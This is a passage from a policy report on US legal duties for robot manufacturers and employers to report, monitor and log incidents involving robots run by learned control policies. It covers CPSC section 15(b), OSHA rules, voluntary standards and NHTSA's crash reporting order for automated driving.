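A manufacturer can't avoid the duty by arguing that nobody understands the policy. The CPSC's interpretation of section 15(b), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), gives the example of a garage fan that fails to switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. The fan is defective because people rely on it, even though the cause of the failure is unknown. A robot that keeps moving after someone tells it to stop would be defective for the same reason. By contrast, a sharp knife is not defective, because it must be sharp to be useful. A manufacturer could defend a robot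 arm's strength on the same grounds, but could hardly defend a policy's errors in interpreting instructions that way.

When deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, a company should consider how feasible it would be to eliminate that risk. A manufacturer that could restrict its whole fleet overnight with a software update would struggle to argue that the risk is reasonable. The number of defective products also matters, and a flaw in a learned policy affects every robot running the same version.

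### Time limits and penalties

"Immediately" means within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If the information is not clearly reportable, the company may investigate for up to ten working days, or longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows up to five working days for information to reach the person responsible for reporting. The company can report without admitting that the robot is defective.

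The CPSC expects companies to evaluate complaints, lawsuits, engineering data and quality control data, including relevant experience from other countries. If a home robot on sale in the US ran the same policy as the warehouse robot in Germany, the broken wrist there could lead to a report to the CPSC.

Section 15(b) comes close to imposing a duty to monitor. The CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. The company must therefore investigate a complaint that a robot swings its arm at people, but it does not have to search for dangers that nobody has brought to its attention. Ignoring collected data is risky because the company should evaluate information such as a list of a robot's unexpected contacts, though it has less to evaluate if it never collects such a list.

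The CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum penalty at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. The next five-yearly adjustment was due by 1 December 2026. Each unreported product counts as a separate violation, so a manufacturer would reach the cap with 143 unreported robots. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* reports at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately.

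Five Democratic senators introduced the *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in August 2026. It would raise the basic maximum penalty to $250,000 per violation and remove the cap for a series of violations. The theoretical maximum for a fleet of 500 home robots would then be $125 million. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026), the CPSC considers the effect on small businesses when it sets a penalty, so a start-up would probably pay much less.

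After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to repair or replace a dangerous product or refund its price. When the CPSC judges whether the company's plan is effective, it must consider whether a repair changes the product's intended functionality. A software update that stops a robot from lifting anything heavier than 1.4 kilograms might protect people, but many owners could no longer use the robot for the tasks they bought it to do.

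Under *15 USC 2084*, manufacturers must also report lawsuits when three suits over death or grievous injury from one model end in settlements or judgments for the injured people within a set two-year period. Severe burns from a kettle would count as grievous, but a simple broken wrist probably would not.

### Robots at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law. Employers' reporting duties are set out in *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. An employer must report a hospitalisation only if the hospital formally admits the worker for care or treatment within 24 hours of the accident. The employer must give the time, the place, the names of the injured and a brief description of the accident, but need not name the robot's manufacturer or the version of the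 policy.

OSHA's requirements do not apply to the manufacturer. OSHA (1982) said in a letter that it "does not regulate the products of manufacturers", and that market pressure generally leads them to make equipment that allows employers to comply. When a lawyer asked how a manufacturer should design machinery to meet OSHA's requirements, OSHA (2021) declined to give design advice and said employers are responsible for compliance. States that run their own workplace safety programmes may set stricter rules, including for machinery.

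The manufacturer of version A, the warehouse robot with conventional protection, appears to have no general federal duty to report accidents or monitor its robots. Consumer product law does not cover machines that consumers do not normally buy or use. The manufacturer would have to report to OSHA if its own technician lost a finger while repairing a robot, but only because it is the technician's employer. Hotel robots are a harder case, because the Consumer Product Safety Act also covers some products that consumers use outside the home but do not buy.

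### What these laws require about logs

Neither consumer nor workplace law requires a robot to record its camera images, its actions or the version of its policy. A full report to the CPSC must include complaints, test results and the number of units sold, but only as far as this information is reasonably available. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* reproduces non-binding advice that companies should have a system for reviewing and keeping complaints and lawsuits. Section 16(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the CPSC require records by rule, but the agency appears to have made no such rule for robots.

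Lawsuits fill part of the gap, because a company that expects to be in court must preserve the relevant evidence it already has. If a robot stores only a week of video, a manufacturer that learns of an injury and lets the robot overwrite the recording could therefore face legal trouble. The duty does not cover recordings the robot never made.

### How voluntary standards acquire force

OSHA has no standards specific to robotics, according to its robotics page, so it relies on rules for all machinery and on the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A published standard is good evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. In a 2021 letter, OSHA warned that employers may have to verify that the products they use meet such standards.

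OSHA could cite a warehouse under the general duty clause for letting people walk beside a fast robot arm without the separation distance required by ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218. It would have more trouble citing a hazard specific to learned policies, such as a robot misinterpreting an instruction that mentions two places, because the robot standards hardly address such hazards.

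OSHA's technical manual also has a chapter on industrial robots, which includes safety considerations for manufacturers. The law firm Orr & Reno explains in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the chapter is not a rule but may support a citation. The financial risk to an employer is modest, since the maximum penalty for a serious violation is $16,550. The Department of Labor (2026) did not adjust its penalties for inflation this year.

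OSHA can also make a standard binding by writing it into a rule. It did this for forklifts, but in 2021 the rule still referred to a standard from 1969. If a robot rule went that long without an update, it would predate most of the technology it governed.

For some equipment, OSHA's rules require certification by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a private organisation that OSHA has approved. Employers, insurers and local electrical inspectors may also ask for certification in other cases. The certificate applies to the design that the laboratory tested, so it gives a customer little information about a policy that the manufacturer has since retrained.

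A warehouse operator can use its purchase contract to require compliance with R15.06 and to add what that standard lacks, such as notice of updates to the robot's control policy and of injuries at other sites. A large retailer can probably insist on these terms, but a small workshop may have to accept the manufacturer's.

Following a standard helps a manufacturer defend a negligence suit but does not guarantee that it will win, because a court may find that the whole industry was careless. Many states also recognise a manufacturer's duty to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale. But the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, describes constant monitoring in the field as too burdensome to require for most products. The main exceptions are prescription drugs and medical devices.

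### The broken wrist in the United States

If the German warehouse accident happened in Ohio on the same Monday, 7 June 2027, and the hospital set the worker's wrist and sent her home, the employer would enter the fracture in its injury records but would not have to notify OSHA. If the hospital admitted her that evening, the employer would have to notify OSHA within 24 hours of learning of the admission. If it admitted her on Thursday instead, the employer would not have to notify OSHA. The manufacturer would not have to inform a federal agency in any of these cases.

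The worker would normally receive workers' compensation, which covers medical costs and part of her wages but generally prevents her from suing her employer for negligence. She can still sue the manufacturer, and her lawyers can demand its logs, test results and records of earlier complaints. If the manufacturer did not fix the fault and a second worker was hurt, those records would show that it had known about the danger.

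In a home, the same injury would probably lead to a report, because the CPSC presumes a fracture is a serious injury. If the householder calls customer service on Monday and engineers replay the incident on Thursday and find that the policy misinterpreted an ordinary instruction, the manufacturer should report by Friday 11 June. If the cause stays unclear, the manufacturer has until 14 June to get the complaint to the right person and until 29 June to investigate, assuming the two periods run one after the other and allowing for a public holiday. It would then have to report by 30 June if the evidence reasonably supported a finding of a defect or an unreasonable risk.

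The manufacturer may have to report a near miss in a home, because the danger is the same as if someone had been hurt, but neither the employer nor the manufacturer has to tell OSHA about a near miss in a warehouse.

For decades, hospital emergency departments have also voluntarily sent the CPSC anonymised records of injuries involving consumer products, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026). Markey objects to the CPSC's current attempt to collect identifiable records of all emergency patients. Emergency department records could show that home robots are breaking wrists, but not which control policy the robots were running.

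### The agencies and the proposed laws

President Trump dismissed three CPSC commissioners in May 2025. A judge reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed the reinstatement in September 2026, and the judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). Two new commissioners restored the agency's quorum on 8 September 2026, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

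Former staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the CPSC weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The agency disagrees, and in October it publicised its inspector general's finding that its leadership and management had improved. Better management would not necessarily give it enough engineers to examine a neural network.

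The main robot bills in Congress concern competition and security. One, described by The Robot Report, would create a national commission on robotics to assess American competitiveness. It made progress in June, according to Demaitre's *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* (2026). The Humanoid ROBOT Act would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using humanoids developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *Cassidy Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans FROM Foreign Robots*, from the Office of Senator Bill Cassidy. In March, Reuters reported plans for a similar bill in *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026). As described, none of these bills would require a manufacturer to monitor its robots or report accidents.

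The states have been more active on AI, but mostly on other risks. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, lists new laws in Illinois, New York and Virginia on matters such as AI developers' safety measures and independent verification. None of the laws' titles mentions robots.

### Mandatory crash reports for automated driving

Cars are the closest US example of mandatory incident reporting for learned controllers. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators that NHTSA has served with it. It covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer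 and control speed while a person supervises.

A company must report a crash on a public road within five days if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a truck towed a vehicle away (only if an automated driving system was involved)

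For automated driving systems, the company must also report many less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. It does not have to decide whether its software was at fault or verify the facts first, so it avoids the judgment that can delay a report under section 15(b) or the EU's Machinery Regulation. A news story or a lawsuit can be enough to trigger the reporting deadline. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

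The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, send an update within ten days, and file a monthly report even when nothing had happened. The amendment dropped these requirements, most duplicate reports, and the tow-away trigger for Level 2 systems. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment "significantly eases" some obligations. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA estimates that the industry's annual workload fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

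NHTSA's defence of the longer deadline is reasonable. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, but the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly after especially noteworthy crashes.

The reports have helped reveal patterns that a single accident would not show. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's self-driving cars in 2024 after a series of incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. It learned of several of these incidents through the order. Waymo recalled the software on more than 1,200 vehicles the following year. Under NHTSA's older rules, companies reported only quarterly, did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and reported a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

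The data are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's first release, in 2022, covered 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most competitors, and its cars transmitted crash data automatically, so the count did not show that its system was more dangerous. The order does not require companies to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies may also claim confidentiality for a report's narrative, which is often the only part that explains what the car did.

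Reporting rules also depend on companies being honest. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres, and the company's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An agency needs staff to catch such omissions, and NHTSA's workforce fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

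NHTSA's crash reporting order runs for three years from April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent. The White House budget office (OMB) lists another planned rule, which would identify ways to test automated driving and measure its safety over time. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

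### For and against the American approach

American law adapts easily to new technology. Section 15(b) applies to any dangerous consumer robot, regardless of whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving" or a policy counts as a safety component. The general duty clause can cover a newly recognised hazard without a new rule. NHTSA introduced crash reporting by order and has amended the order three times, while the EU's equivalent for high-risk AI in machinery still awaits a delegated act.

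Liability also gives manufacturers a financial reason to improve safety while letting them choose how. Storing a year of video from the example fleet of 500 robots would cost about $1.3 million. If the recordings helped prevent two injuries that would each have cost the manufacturer $1 million in damages, it would save more than it spent on storage. A company that knows its own robots may also find a cheaper way to prevent those injuries than a regulator would choose.

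The threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers the least incentive to monitor where monitoring matters most. Prevention looks worthwhile to a manufacturer only if it expects an injury, a lawsuit and a payout, and its estimates may not include a rare failure in a new control policy at all. A start-up with little money may go bankrupt instead of paying. Lawsuits also usually follow injuries, so near misses create little pressure to monitor, and the data a manufacturer collects can be used as evidence against it. Penalties under section 15(b) do not correct this, because they punish companies for failing to report what they knew or should have known and seldom apply to a failure to monitor.

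Manufacturers also learn little from each other's accidents. The CPSC generally can't publish a section 15(b) report unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement, published a safety finding or obtained the manufacturer's consent. Private lawsuit settlements are often confidential too. If one company's robots injure people behind shelves, its competitors may not find out and may make the same mistake.

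The CPSC could require reports on home robots without a new law. The Consumer Product Safety Act lets it do so by general or special order, much as NHTSA does, although confidentiality rules would limit what it could publish. The CPSC could request operating hours and policy versions as well as injuries, which would avoid the main weakness of the car data. OSHA has no comparable power over manufacturers of warehouse robots, so Congress would probably have to act.
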